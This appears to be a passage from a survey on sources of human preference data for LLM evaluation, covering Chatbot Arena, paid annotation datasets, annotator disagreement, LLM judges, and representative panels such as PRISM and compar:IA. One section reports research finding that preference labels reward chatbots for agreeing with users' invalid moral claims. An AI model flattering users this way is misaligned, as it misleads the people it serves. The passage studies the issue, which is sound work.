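More equal sampling meets part of the fourth request. Arena's reweighting of votes corrects the ratings for the remaining differences in sampling, but it does not change which companies receive the prompts. Arena also still gives companies conversation data from their private tests to help them improve their models. Only 20% of battles have to be between two public models, so up to 80% could include a private one.

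Arena can also now finish a private test after as few as 1,000 votes, although it says most take more. With 1,000 votes, the standard error is about 11 points, and luck would raise the top score among 27 equally good versions by about 22 points. The preliminary tag shows that a model was tested privately, but not how many other versions its maker tried.

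## Paid annotators: crowd workers, experts and their disagreements

Chatbot Arena counts votes from anyone who visits, but companies and laboratories that pay for preference labels can choose their annotators, give them instructions and reject poor work. They must decide where to recruit, how to screen applicants, which rating scale to use, how many people judge each item, and how to combine several judgements into one label. Later users of the data depend on these decisions but often cannot see them.

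### How four teams made their labels

HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, comes from chats between crowd workers and the company's models. At each turn, the worker saw two answers and chose the more helpful and honest one. For a separate part of the data, workers tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful of the two. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), most of the data came from American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and at first about 20 people produced 80% of it.

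Anthropic screened its crowd workers by reading their conversations, assuming that good writers would also be good judges, and mostly let them decide what "helpful" meant. The workers' choices matched those of Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, and the workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. OpenAI screened more carefully for its InstructGPT models, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). It tested applicants before hiring about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

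The Anthropic team counted about 162,000 comparisons in the dataset. Chiang and colleagues list 338,704 conversations for it, roughly twice as many, probably because the public files store each comparison as two conversations. If so, the 143 annotators made an average of about 1,100 choices each, rather than 2,400.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that 58 people, mostly graduate students, judged answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 written questions. They earned $20 for judging 20 questions, or about $35 an hour. Their instructions were to ignore the length of the answers and use the tie button sparingly.

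MultiPref has 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. Two ordinary crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair on a five-point scale. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 189 annotators came from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. The team chose experts partly by education, so an expert did not necessarily know the subject of every prompt.

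*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that NVIDIA built with about 1,000 American annotators from the contractor Scale AI. Over 95% of the prompts come from ShareGPT. Annotators scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities instead of choosing between answers, so a preference is the difference between two answers' scores. Three people scored each answer, and two more joined if the first three differed widely. The team then kept the three scores that agreed most. It also removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and the roughly 10% of samples that still had large differences. In all, the team discarded about half of the annotations.

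Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 at the start to 0.706 after the team clarified its guidelines and tightened its checks, and to 0.791 after the last filter. Part of this rise is automatic, because the filter discards the scores furthest from the rest. If five people score an answer 0, 1, 3, 4 and 4, keeping the closest three leaves 3, 4 and 4 and removes both low scores. When Zhang's team restored the discarded annotations, kappa for the resulting preferences was only 0.389.

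The releases differ in what they reveal about the people who made the labels:

| Dataset | Judgements per item | What the public data show about annotators |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | One | Nothing |
| MT-Bench | Varies | An ID for each person, marked as author or expert |
| MultiPref | Four | Individual labels, marked as crowd or expert |
| HelpSteer2 | Three to five, three kept | At first only combined scores; individual ones later |

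### Experts and crowd workers on the same answers

MultiPref has labels from both experts and crowd workers, which allows a direct test of whether it matters who judges. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the two groups on the 2,885 items where both experts agreed with each other and both crowd workers did too. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these items (about 680). They preferred opposite answers on 9.2% of the 2,885 (about 265). In most of the other disagreements, one group preferred an answer and the other called a tie.

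On MT-Bench, Jha compared labels from the benchmark's authors with labels from the experts they had recruited. The two groups gave different labels on 30.5% of 246 items and picked opposite winners on 8.5%. Yet on both datasets, ranking the six models by either group's labels produced the same order.

These figures do not measure how much of the disagreement comes from expertise, because annotators in the same pool also disagree. The two experts on a MultiPref item disagreed 50.1% of the time. Suppose 70% of experts prefer answer A to a question and 30% prefer B. If two random pairs of experts each agree internally, the pairs will name opposite winners 26% of the time. To isolate the effect of expertise, a researcher would need to compare two pairs from the same pool, but MultiPref has only one pair from each pool per item.

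### Why the ranking survived

Reversed verdicts can cancel out in a model's win rate. Suppose experts prefer a model in 550 of 1,000 comparisons, and crowd workers reverse 92 of the experts' verdicts. If 46 reversals go each way, the model still has 550 wins. If 51 go against it and 41 go in its favour, it has 540, and its win rate falls by one percentage point. It would lose 9.2 points only if every reversal went against it.

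This works only when the reversals have little to do with which model wrote the answer. If crowd workers always preferred longer answers, a model that wrote briefly would keep losing votes. In MultiPref, switching from experts to crowd workers changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Reversals in random directions would typically change a model's win rate by only about one point, even at the highest reversal rate Jha reports, so the two groups probably favour somewhat different models.

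Two neighbouring models swap places when the difference between their shifts exceeds the gap between them. Jha puts the standard deviation of that difference at 2.6 points. If K models are evenly spaced with gaps of g points, Jha's estimates match this formula:

P(at least one swap) = 1 − Φ(g / 2.6)^(K − 1)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below the point x standard deviations above the mean. Adding models to the same range of win rates narrows each gap and creates more pairs that can swap.

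| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given pair swaps | Chance of at least one swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 99.97% |

Jha also resampled the MultiPref items at random many times, and at least one model changed rank in 28% of the samples. This figure matches the first row, which the paper treats as support for the larger estimates. But the real leaderboard's gaps are uneven (11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points), and using them in the same calculation gives about a 61% chance of a swap. The match is therefore weaker support than it looks, though the higher figure strengthens Jha's argument that the ranking survived partly by luck.

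The formula also assumes that shifts are independent and normally distributed, and six models are too few to test this properly. The estimates cover any change in the order, but most changes would be swaps between adjacent models, and a swap between two nearly equal models may not matter much.

### Breaking ties

Each pool has two people, so there is often no majority, as when one expert chooses A and the other chooses B. The researcher then needs a rule to decide the result. Jha tried several rules on the whole of MultiPref. Under "A over B over tie", A wins if either person chose it, and B wins if one person chose B and the other chose a tie.

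| Rule | Different label | Opposite winner | Models that moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only items where each pool agrees | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Call every split a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| A over B over tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| B over tie over A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| A over tie over B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

The share of opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, even though the votes are the same. The 2.5% and 9.2% figures appear to count the same items, roughly 265, divided by all 10,461 items for the first and by 2,885 for the second.

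The last rule scrambles the ranking. Jha attributes this to an imbalance in the data, where B wins 1.78 times as often as A, and says that the main leaderboard used "A over B over tie". However, a separate analysis of whether the pools disagree more about closely matched models found disagreement rates of 48.1%, 50.3% and 51.4%. Their average is almost exactly the 49.8% of the last rule, so the paper may not have used one rule throughout. This problem doesn't affect the result for items on which each pool agreed internally, because it needs no tie-breaking rule.

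### Noise or taste

HelpSteer2's filters treat most disagreement as noise, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of it reflects personal preference. An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that people's choices can be unreliable. Fifty people from Prolific chose between pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. In four trials per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They did not object 91% of the time, and some praised the answer they had just rejected. Their original choices matched HH-RLHF's labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

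Failing to notice a swap does not prove that the first choice was arbitrary. The page did not show the two answers side by side, and some participants may have noticed but said nothing. The low agreement with HH-RLHF is more direct evidence of unreliable labels, though it could also mean that the two groups wanted different things.

Noise in preference labels is also hard to detect once the labels are in use. Wu reversed some of the labels in HH-RLHF data, then used the data to train reward models, which learn from such labels to score answers. With 10% of the labels reversed, a small model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

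Zhang and colleagues argue that disagreements between annotators reflect real differences in preference. They found that annotators preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, after leaving out pairs with only ties or slight preferences. In the samples of these pairs that they read, length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. For example, when asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and a reasonable person could prefer either. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

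The researchers inferred these reasons from the text, and a difference in length between two answers may not be why someone chose one. Still, their examples strongly suggest that some dissenting votes are not mistakes. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) points out that an annotator whose labels are far from the average may belong to a community that the text affects and know more about it than the other annotators. In that case, deleting that person's label would make the dataset more consistent but less accurate.

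Unclear instructions are another cause of disagreement. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, using text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies. The three researchers, 13 language models and 165 crowd workers all followed the same written rules. On one task, rewriting the rules raised the researchers' agreement from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Such a large gain suggests that their first disagreements came partly from unclear rules, not only from carelessness or fixed differences of opinion.

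Most of the models agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another, while the crowd workers agreed with the researchers less. All three groups tended to be divided over the same texts. But whether a speech mentions taxes is a narrower question than which of two answers is better, and written instructions can't settle whether a reader should like long answers.

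Having more people judge each item at least shows where they disagree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) collected five judgements per item for UPHELD, a dataset of conversations written by professional script writers. Annotators compared a model's next line with the writer's for content and style, and judged whether the model's line was reasonable. Average kappa was 0.33, and all five annotators agreed on only about a quarter of items. In a pilot, people had trouble ranking two lines that were both reasonable, as a preference label requires, so the team asked for a yes or no instead.

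Five labels still cannot show whether an annotator who disagrees with the others would give the same answer next week. Asking the same people again would help separate stable preferences from noise, and experts' explanations of their judgments may be a poor substitute for this. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) adapted a model to imitate nine experts who had scored business proposals. Adding an expert's stated criteria made the imitation worse for seven of the nine.

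### Annotators who use AI

Some labels that researchers call human may come partly from a chatbot. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 finding that 34% of Prolific participants admitted using language models to answer open-ended questions. In their own survey, 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers said they had seen at least one AI-generated answer.

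Both figures are for writing tasks, and there is no good estimate for preference labels. Choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing one, so annotators may have less reason to ask a chatbot, though two long technical answers could still tempt them. AI use would also be harder to catch, because the researchers in the survey mostly relied on writing style and suspicious speed, and a click provides no writing to examine.

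If a third of supposedly human labels did come from AI, LLM judges would appear to agree with people more often than they do. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude agreed with one another on 94% to 96% of decisive verdicts, and with people on 83% to 87%. If 34% of the labels came from another model, a judge that agreed with people 84% of the time would appear to agree with them about 88% of the time.

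AI can also influence people who make the final choice themselves. When MT-Bench's annotators disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its reasoning, and they were willing to change their vote in 34% of cases. GPT-4 and the annotators agreed on 66% of votes, counting ties. If the annotators had changed 34% of the votes on which they disagreed with GPT-4, agreement would have risen to about 78% without any improvement in GPT-4. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a larger experiment with 410 annotators, found that showing people a model's suggestions made their labels more like the model's and raised the model's score when it was graded against those labels.

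A dataset's documentation needs to state which tools annotators could use. The guidelines for human annotators in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, mention both language models and web search. Labels from people who may consult a chatbot can be more accurate, but they are poor evidence that a chatbot judges as people do.

### Which people a judge agrees with

Developers often justify an LLM judge by reporting how often it agrees with "humans". Jha tested three judges on MultiPref, and all three agreed more with its crowd workers than with its experts.

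| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

A developer could truthfully report 47% or 54% for the first judge, depending on which annotators the dataset's makers had hired. These figures include only items where the judge gave the same verdict after the order of the two answers was reversed. When Jha included all items, the gaps shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and two of the three were no longer clearly different from zero. Jha suggests that the judges may have learned crowd workers' tastes from their training data, but did not test this.

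LLM judges can also agree more with experts than with the crowd. Chiang and colleagues had experts recheck Chatbot Arena votes, looking up facts before deciding. GPT-4 agreed with the original voters 75.6% of the time and with the experts 76% to 81% of the time, though the samples were small.

The choice of items matters at least as much. GPT-4's agreement with MT-Bench's annotators rose from 66% to 85% once the researchers dropped ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. Agreement also ranged from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. On UPHELD, a judge using a five-point scale matched the most common human score 63% of the time when all five annotators agreed, but only 38% when three or four did. A developer who tests a judge only on items where people agree will overestimate how well it does on the rest.

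When people disagree about which answer is better, a benchmark's judge can consistently favour one side. Zhang and colleagues used a model trained on annotators' scores to find the 50 WildBench prompts most likely to divide people. In 21 of them, the disagreement was over whether a chatbot should comply or refuse, and WildBench's judge always favoured the answer that complied. A chatbot trained to refuse such requests would lose points on all 21, even if many of its customers wanted it to refuse.

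## PRISM, Community Alignment and compar:IA: preferences from wider populations

Volunteers on Chatbot Arena and crowd workers in the United States supplied most of the votes and labels described so far. Three projects have tried to reach other people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to chatbots and rate the answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, for which Meta paid people in five countries to choose between answers. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the French government's website of the same name, where anyone can compare two chatbots.

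| | PRISM | Community Alignment | compar:IA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Prolific, £9 an hour | Data-labelling platform, $28 to $90 an hour | Open website, unpaid |
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 | Over 300,000 visitors, unknown number of voters |
| Countries | 75, by birth | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | Not recorded |
| Languages | 99% English | 66% not English | 89% French |
| Judgements | 27,172 sets of rated answers | 233,319 comparisons | 149,209 votes and 92,841 reactions by May 2026 |
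| Released with the judgements | Detailed profile of each person | Each person's choices, with written reasons for 44% | Conversations, model names, anonymous visitor ID |

### PRISM: recomputing a ranking for each group

Kirk's team recruited participants in late 2023. For the United Kingdom and the United States, they filled a quota of 300 people in each country to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, though the samples were still somewhat skewed. They ran 33 separate studies in other countries so that no single country would dominate its region.

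Each participant filled in a survey and then had six conversations: two on any topic, two on topics that reflected their values, and two on controversial topics. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, writing two answers per turn for the participant to rate.

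An ID links each rating to the person's survey. The survey covers age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, country and level of English, along with the person's own description of their values and of how a chatbot should behave. To rank the models for one group, a researcher keeps only that group's ratings, turns them into wins and losses between models, and refits the ranking.

Model rankings varied considerably by region. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and Mistral-7B rose seven places in Africa. Some of this variation is probably due to chance. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the scores of the ten best models became hard to tell apart. About 900 people came from outside the two census samples, spread over several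 regions, so the regional groups cannot be much larger than a few hundred.

The researchers also asked what would happen if one group chose a model for everyone. They drew small panels from the American sample, identified each panel's favourite model, and measured how highly other participants had rated it. Panels of 100 men chose worse models for the population than panels of 100 people drawn from the whole sample. Panels of 100 white people chose slightly better models on average, but their choices left non-white participants worse off. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's first choice among four.

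PRISM's overall ranking also differs from Chatbot Arena's. GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and some open models did better. The different participants may be one reason, but PRISM's conversations were also often about controversial subjects, and the researchers told the models to keep answers to 50 words, which may have affected the ranking too.

PRISM's sample still leans white, Western and educated. Everyone in it spoke English and did paid tasks online, and only 10% said they were unfamiliar with language models. The models date from 2023, so the ranking is out of date. Researchers still use the data to study individual tastes, as in *PRISM-X* (2026), because few other datasets link preferences to detailed profiles.

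### One rater per answer

To tell whether two people agree, a researcher needs both to judge the same thing. In PRISM, each participant wrote their own prompts and rated answers that nobody else saw. If one person scores an answer 80 and another scores a different answer 40, the second answer may be worse, or the second person may be stricter or want something else from a chatbot. Each person's average score gives some idea of how strict they are, but it does not show whether they would rank the same answers as someone else would. Jha had to leave PRISM out of his comparison of experts and crowd workers for this reason.

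Some participants happened to ask the same question. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists. Kirk's team found that people's preferences still differed in such cases, but each person saw new answers from up to four models, which could partly explain the difference in preferences.

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) collected new ratings of 100 PRISM exchanges, with about nine ratings of each answer as text and another nine or so as speech. That is enough to measure agreement on those exchanges, but the study left out the conversations about values and controversies, where Kirk's team expected people to disagree most.

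### Community Alignment: when all the answers are alike

Meta's researchers began with a different problem, which is that a preference label can only record a choice between the answers offered. For example, a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" may want a reply that draws on religious faith. If all four candidate answers are secular, the user cannot express that preference by choosing one.

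To see how often this happens, the team had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples in all five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday requests with four answers to each. Three of the answers were hand-picked to represent the two ends and the middle of a scale of values, such as traditional to secular or security to self-expression. The fourth was an ordinary answer from Llama-3.3-70B. The team then had 21 models answer the same requests and used GPT-4o to place their answers on the same scales.

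People's choices varied widely within every country. Almost all of the models' English answers favored secular values and self-expression, and the team calculated that these answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. That figure may be too low because the main analysis left out every case in which someone preferred the ordinary Llama answer. People who chose for other reasons, such as writing style, would also tend to score near the middle of each scale and could be counted as poorly matched.

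The evidence about the candidate answers is stronger. When a model wrote four answers to the same request, an average of only 15% of the sets contained even one traditional answer. If each answer has the same chance p of being traditional, then:

chance of at least one in four = 1 − (1 − p)⁴

For this to be 15%, p must be about 4%, or one answer in 25. Someone who always preferred a traditional answer could then show that preference in only 15% of comparisons, however many they made.

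Collecting answers from more models did not solve the problem. Zhang, Milli and colleagues took PRISM's prompts and its original answers from 21 models, had GPT-4o choose the answer that best fitted a given set of values, and trained models on those choices. The trained models showed little sign of having learned the values. The team then asked a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets containing a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. Models fine-tuned on choices between these answers beat their original versions about 70% to 90% of the time when GPT-4o judged how well they reflected the chosen values.

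The team used this method to build Community Alignment. Its annotators came from a data-labelling platform, not the YouGov survey, and chose among four answers. A model had written three of these to differ in values. The annotators wrote some of the opening prompts and every later message, while the other opening prompts were set in advance. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can measure how much they agreed. The team calls this a first for preference datasets, although MultiPref already had four judgements per item.

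The answers were written to differ from one another, so they are not the ones a user would normally see, and the choices between them cannot be used to rank competing chatbots. The annotators are also less representative than the survey sample. Only 2,215 of the 3,603 belong to the subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, and the dataset includes people from Africa, China or the Middle East only if they live in one of the five countries.

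### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

Developers worry that human preference labels teach chatbots to flatter users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment and Anthropic's crowd-worker dataset, HH-RLHF. An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 (strongly challenges the user's claim) to 6 (explicitly endorses it). The researchers then checked whether people had preferred the higher-scoring answer.

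| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Same score | Preferred answer agreed less | Agreed more, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows that Community Alignment's smaller preference for agreement is not just a result of its many ties.

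Agreement is often the right response, so the researchers also judged whether each claim was valid. When a factual claim was valid, people in all three datasets preferred the more agreeable answer. The datasets differed most on invalid claims about morals and relationships, where the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, but a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment. A developer who trained on Chatbot Arena votes would therefore be more likely to reward a chatbot for telling users they were right to treat a friend badly.

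Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that more representative annotators and more varied answers might help. Their comparison can't show which, if either, helps, because the datasets also differ in prompts, instructions and models. Community Alignment's answers were designed to differ in values, so they may differ less in how far they challenge the user. Three of these researchers also helped create Community Alignment.

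### compar:IA: a public service open to anyone

France's Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate opened compar:IA in October 2024, partly because little preference data existed in French. Visitors tick a box to consent to reuse of the data, then compare two unnamed models, much as on Chatbot Arena. They can also react to individual messages, and afterwards the site estimates how much energy the answers used.

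Visitors to compar:IA don't need an account, which makes it easy to take part, but the site doesn't record their age, occupation, education or location. As a result, nobody can recompute its ranking for older people, or even tell how many of the votes come from France rather than from French speakers elsewhere.

Schools and universities use the site heavily. Science and education together account for 32% of topics, and Termignon's team expected more than 1.5 million students to use compar:IA in 2026 through a national digital-skills programme. Even so, the team thinks its visitors are unusually interested in AI, and that many avoid entering confidential work because the site may publish it. compar:IA therefore widens the range of languages in preference data more clearly than the range of people.

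The government publishes the data under an open licence, though it restricts the use of some models' answers for training. Before publication, the team uses a language model to screen for personal information and removes every conversation the model flags, about 5% of the total. Removing whole conversations loses more data than replacing names with markers, but leaves the remaining prompts intact.

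French voters also respond to presentation. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 decisive votes in French. After adjustment for length and other features, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to 52.6%. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. The researchers, one of whom works on compar:IA, found no evidence that the adjusted ranking was a better measure of ability, and recommended publishing both rankings.

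### The same answer, shown faster

Voters on compar:IA also judge how an answer appears on the screen. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that slower answers had an advantage, the opposite of what the site's designers expected. The evidence came from a cost-saving measure that worked like an experiment.

From March 2026, when a visitor typed a prompt that a model had recently answered, the site randomly either requested a new answer or reused a stored one. New answers appeared gradually, as the model wrote them, and took a median of 4.3 seconds. Stored answers were supposed to appear gradually too, but a software fault cut the delays short, and half were complete within 0.3 seconds.

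In 474 decisive votes between a stored answer and a new one, the stored answer won 22% of the time, a deficit of about 220 points on the usual rating scale. The wording did not cause this gap, since the 265 texts that received votes in both forms won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared almost at once. Voters were also more likely to call the same text superficial or incorrect when it appeared almost at once.

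The researchers then looked at 324,029 conversations in which both answers appeared gradually but some took longer than usual because the companies running the models were busy. Slower answers did not win noticeably more or fewer votes. But when the wait doubled, the share of visitors who asked a second question fell by about 1.3 percentage points, from 23%. In WildChat, too, slower replies made users less likely to continue. Votes between two equally slow models can't measure this effect.

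The 474 votes are only 0.3% of the votes in the release that Chen, Zhu and Zheng used, so the fault probably did little harm to compar:IA's overall ranking. Most of the affected prompts were also short and repeated, such as a request for the capital of France. The size of the effect still matters to anyone who runs a comparison site, because showing one company's answers differently could outweigh a large difference in quality. The effect also suggests that voters may call an answer "incorrect" without having found a mistake in it.

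### Rankings from stratified panels

A newer leaderboard, HUMAINE, combines blind comparisons with a recruited panel. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) report its results for 28 models, from 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and the United States, in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They recruited set numbers of people by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, then weighted the results to match the census. Participants chose their own topic, sent each message to both models, and had to chat for at least three turns before judging the models.

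Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Gemini 2.5 Pro led the overall ranking and did best with older people. Rankings from a site whose voters are mostly young could therefore mislead an older person choosing a chatbot, although they might still have the right model in first place.

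All three researchers work for Prolific, which supplied the panel and sells this kind of recruitment. They have released the data, so others can check the results. The study covers only two countries and did not set quotas for education or income. Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* mentions additional participants from Asia-Pacific, the Middle East and North Africa, but the main panel is still British and American.

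Scale AI, a data-labelling company, launched SEAL Showdown in September 2025. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, registered users chat freely with the models, and their preferences are used to rank them. Bloomberg Government's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that the users come from more than 100 countries and receive free access to expensive models instead of pay. Scale AI publishes separate rankings by country, age, education and language. These users probably use the models for their own work more than a paid panel does, but they chose to join, so the ranking for people over 55, for example, reflects only the preferences of older people who wanted free access.

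### What representative recruitment costs

The wages are modest by the standards of AI companies. At £9 an hour for about 70 minutes, PRISM's 1,500 participants would have earned a total of £15,750, and a typical 15-minute HUMAINE session costs £2.25. The drawbacks for the quality of the evidence are more serious than the expense.

A panel that matches the population can still produce an unusual set of prompts. PRISM's instructions steered two thirds of the conversations towards values or controversy, and this changed the ranking. The open model Zephyr-7B did well on controversial subjects but not in free conversation, while Claude 2 did the reverse. HUMAINE let people choose their topics, yet 71.5% of its conversations were requests for information. OpenAI's researchers found that such requests made up 24% of ChatGPT messages in July 2025. The two studies used different categories, but the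 gap is large enough to suggest that people who are paid to chat for a quarter of an hour often look for something to ask. They also have less reason to care about the answer than someone who needs it for a real task.

Dividing a panel into groups soon leaves too few votes in each group to compare models precisely. Each of HUMAINE's 22 groups made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so each of the 28 models appeared in about 130 to 190 comparisons per group. A win rate based on that many votes has a margin of error of seven to nine percentage points. Petrova and colleagues reduce this noise with a statistical model that keeps each group's ratings close to the overall ones unless its votes clearly differ. This makes false differences less likely but can hide real ones in small groups.

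Comparing particular pairs of models is harder still. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses a later version of the HUMAINE data, limited to 15 models. The largest ethnic group in that data has 14,266 votes and the smallest has 1,392. The 15 models form 105 pairs, so the smallest group has an average of 13 votes per pair, which gives a margin of error of about 27 points. Determining which of two good models that group prefers would require a much larger panel.

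## How the sources compare, and how to document and sample them

Public logs, volunteer votes and recruited panels each leave out different people, so the right source depends on what an evaluator wants to claim. The table compares eleven sources. "Contamination" covers scripted prompts, repeats, faulty records and anything else an evaluator could mistake for ordinary use or an ordinary judgement.

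| Source | Who is in it | Why they took part | What they agreed to | User identifier | Dates | Known contamination | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Mostly hobbyists and researchers | To try out models | Terms allowing release | None | April–August 2023, no date per chat | Repeats, jailbreak templates | How visitors treat different models |
| WildChat | People who wanted free GPT access | Free access | Publication, confirmed twice | Hashed IP | April 2023–July 2025 | Templated prompts, mostly after September 2024 | Roughly which failures are common |
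| ShareGPT | Early ChatGPT users | To show someone a chat | A public link, not research | None | From December 2022, no date per chat | Unexplained selection; Vicuna trained on it | What some early chats looked like |
| ShareChat | People whose share links reached a web archive | To show someone a chat | A share link, not research | None on most platforms | April 2023–October 2025 | Missing sources and web addresses | What people share from commercial chatbots |
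| Company logs | The company's customers, with exclusions | To get something done | Terms of service | Account | Continuous | Automated accounts | Forecasts for the same product |
| Chatbot Arena votes | Volunteers | Free models, curiosity | Terms allowing release | Hashed IP in the 2024 log | Since April 2023 | Repeats, careless votes | Which answers its visitors prefer |
| HH-RLHF | Mostly American crowd workers | Pay | A paid task | None | Published 2022 | Files probably list each comparison twice | What a small pool preferred |
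| MultiPref | Crowd workers and screened experts | Pay | A paid task | Separate labels, marked by pool | Published 2024 | Annotators' use of chatbots unknown | Whether the two pools disagree |
| PRISM | 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries | Pay | A paid study | Participant ID with profile | Late 2023 | Instructions steered most topics | How different groups rate older models |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people in five countries | Pay | A paid task | Each person's choices | Published 2025 | A model wrote answers to differ in values | How far people agree about the same answers |
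| compar:IA | French-speaking visitors, many in education | To compare models | Reuse of the data | Anonymous visitor ID | Since October 2024 | Display fault from March 2026 | What French-language visitors prefer |

Missing identifiers and dates limit a source more than its size does. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) studies how people's habits with chatbots form. It uses WildChat because the metadata allow comparisons over time, and notes that LMSYS-Chat-1M's metadata are limited.

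### Six questions to ask about a source

An evaluator can't repair most of these weaknesses, but can check whether the people behind a source have been open about them. For a reputable source, the answer to each of these questions should be yes:

- Did a named person or organisation collect the data?
- Did the collector publish the terms that contributors accepted?
- Can a researcher find the exact version behind a result?
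- Did the collector disclose what they left out?
- Can outsiders examine the data?
- Did the collector disclose any interest in the results?

ShareGPT's public copies meet almost none of these criteria, since the person who scraped them is anonymous and did not explain how the conversations were selected. OpenAI disclosed which ChatGPT conversations its researchers excluded, and its interest in the results is obvious, but outsiders can't examine the logs. Chatbot Arena publishes its votes but only some of the conversation text, and it sells evaluations to companies it ranks.

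Hiding exclusions is a worse failure than keeping data private. Readers can treat a result from private data as the company's own account and give it less weight, but if a collector hides exclusions, they can't guess whether the result is too high or too low. A source can pass all six tests and still contain the wrong people for a given claim, as WildChat does for claims about typical chatbot users.

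### What a provenance record should contain

The best-known format for such a record is *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). It groups its questions under motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. It advises dataset creators to read the questions before collecting data, while they can still change their plans, and warns against treating them as a checklist. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) lists several alternatives, including Bender and Friedman's 2018 data statements, which are for language data and put more emphasis on who the speakers and annotators are.

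Dataset creators tend to leave out the documentation that evaluators need most. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025), an audit of public datasets, found that documentation was most complete for intended uses and least complete for collection and processing.

The record below draws on two papers that handle those parts well. For each WildChat sample, Kireyev gives the dates, the exact model version, the number of users and the share of conversations from repeat users. Biswas and Lin trace their sample from the files they downloaded to the exchanges they analysed.

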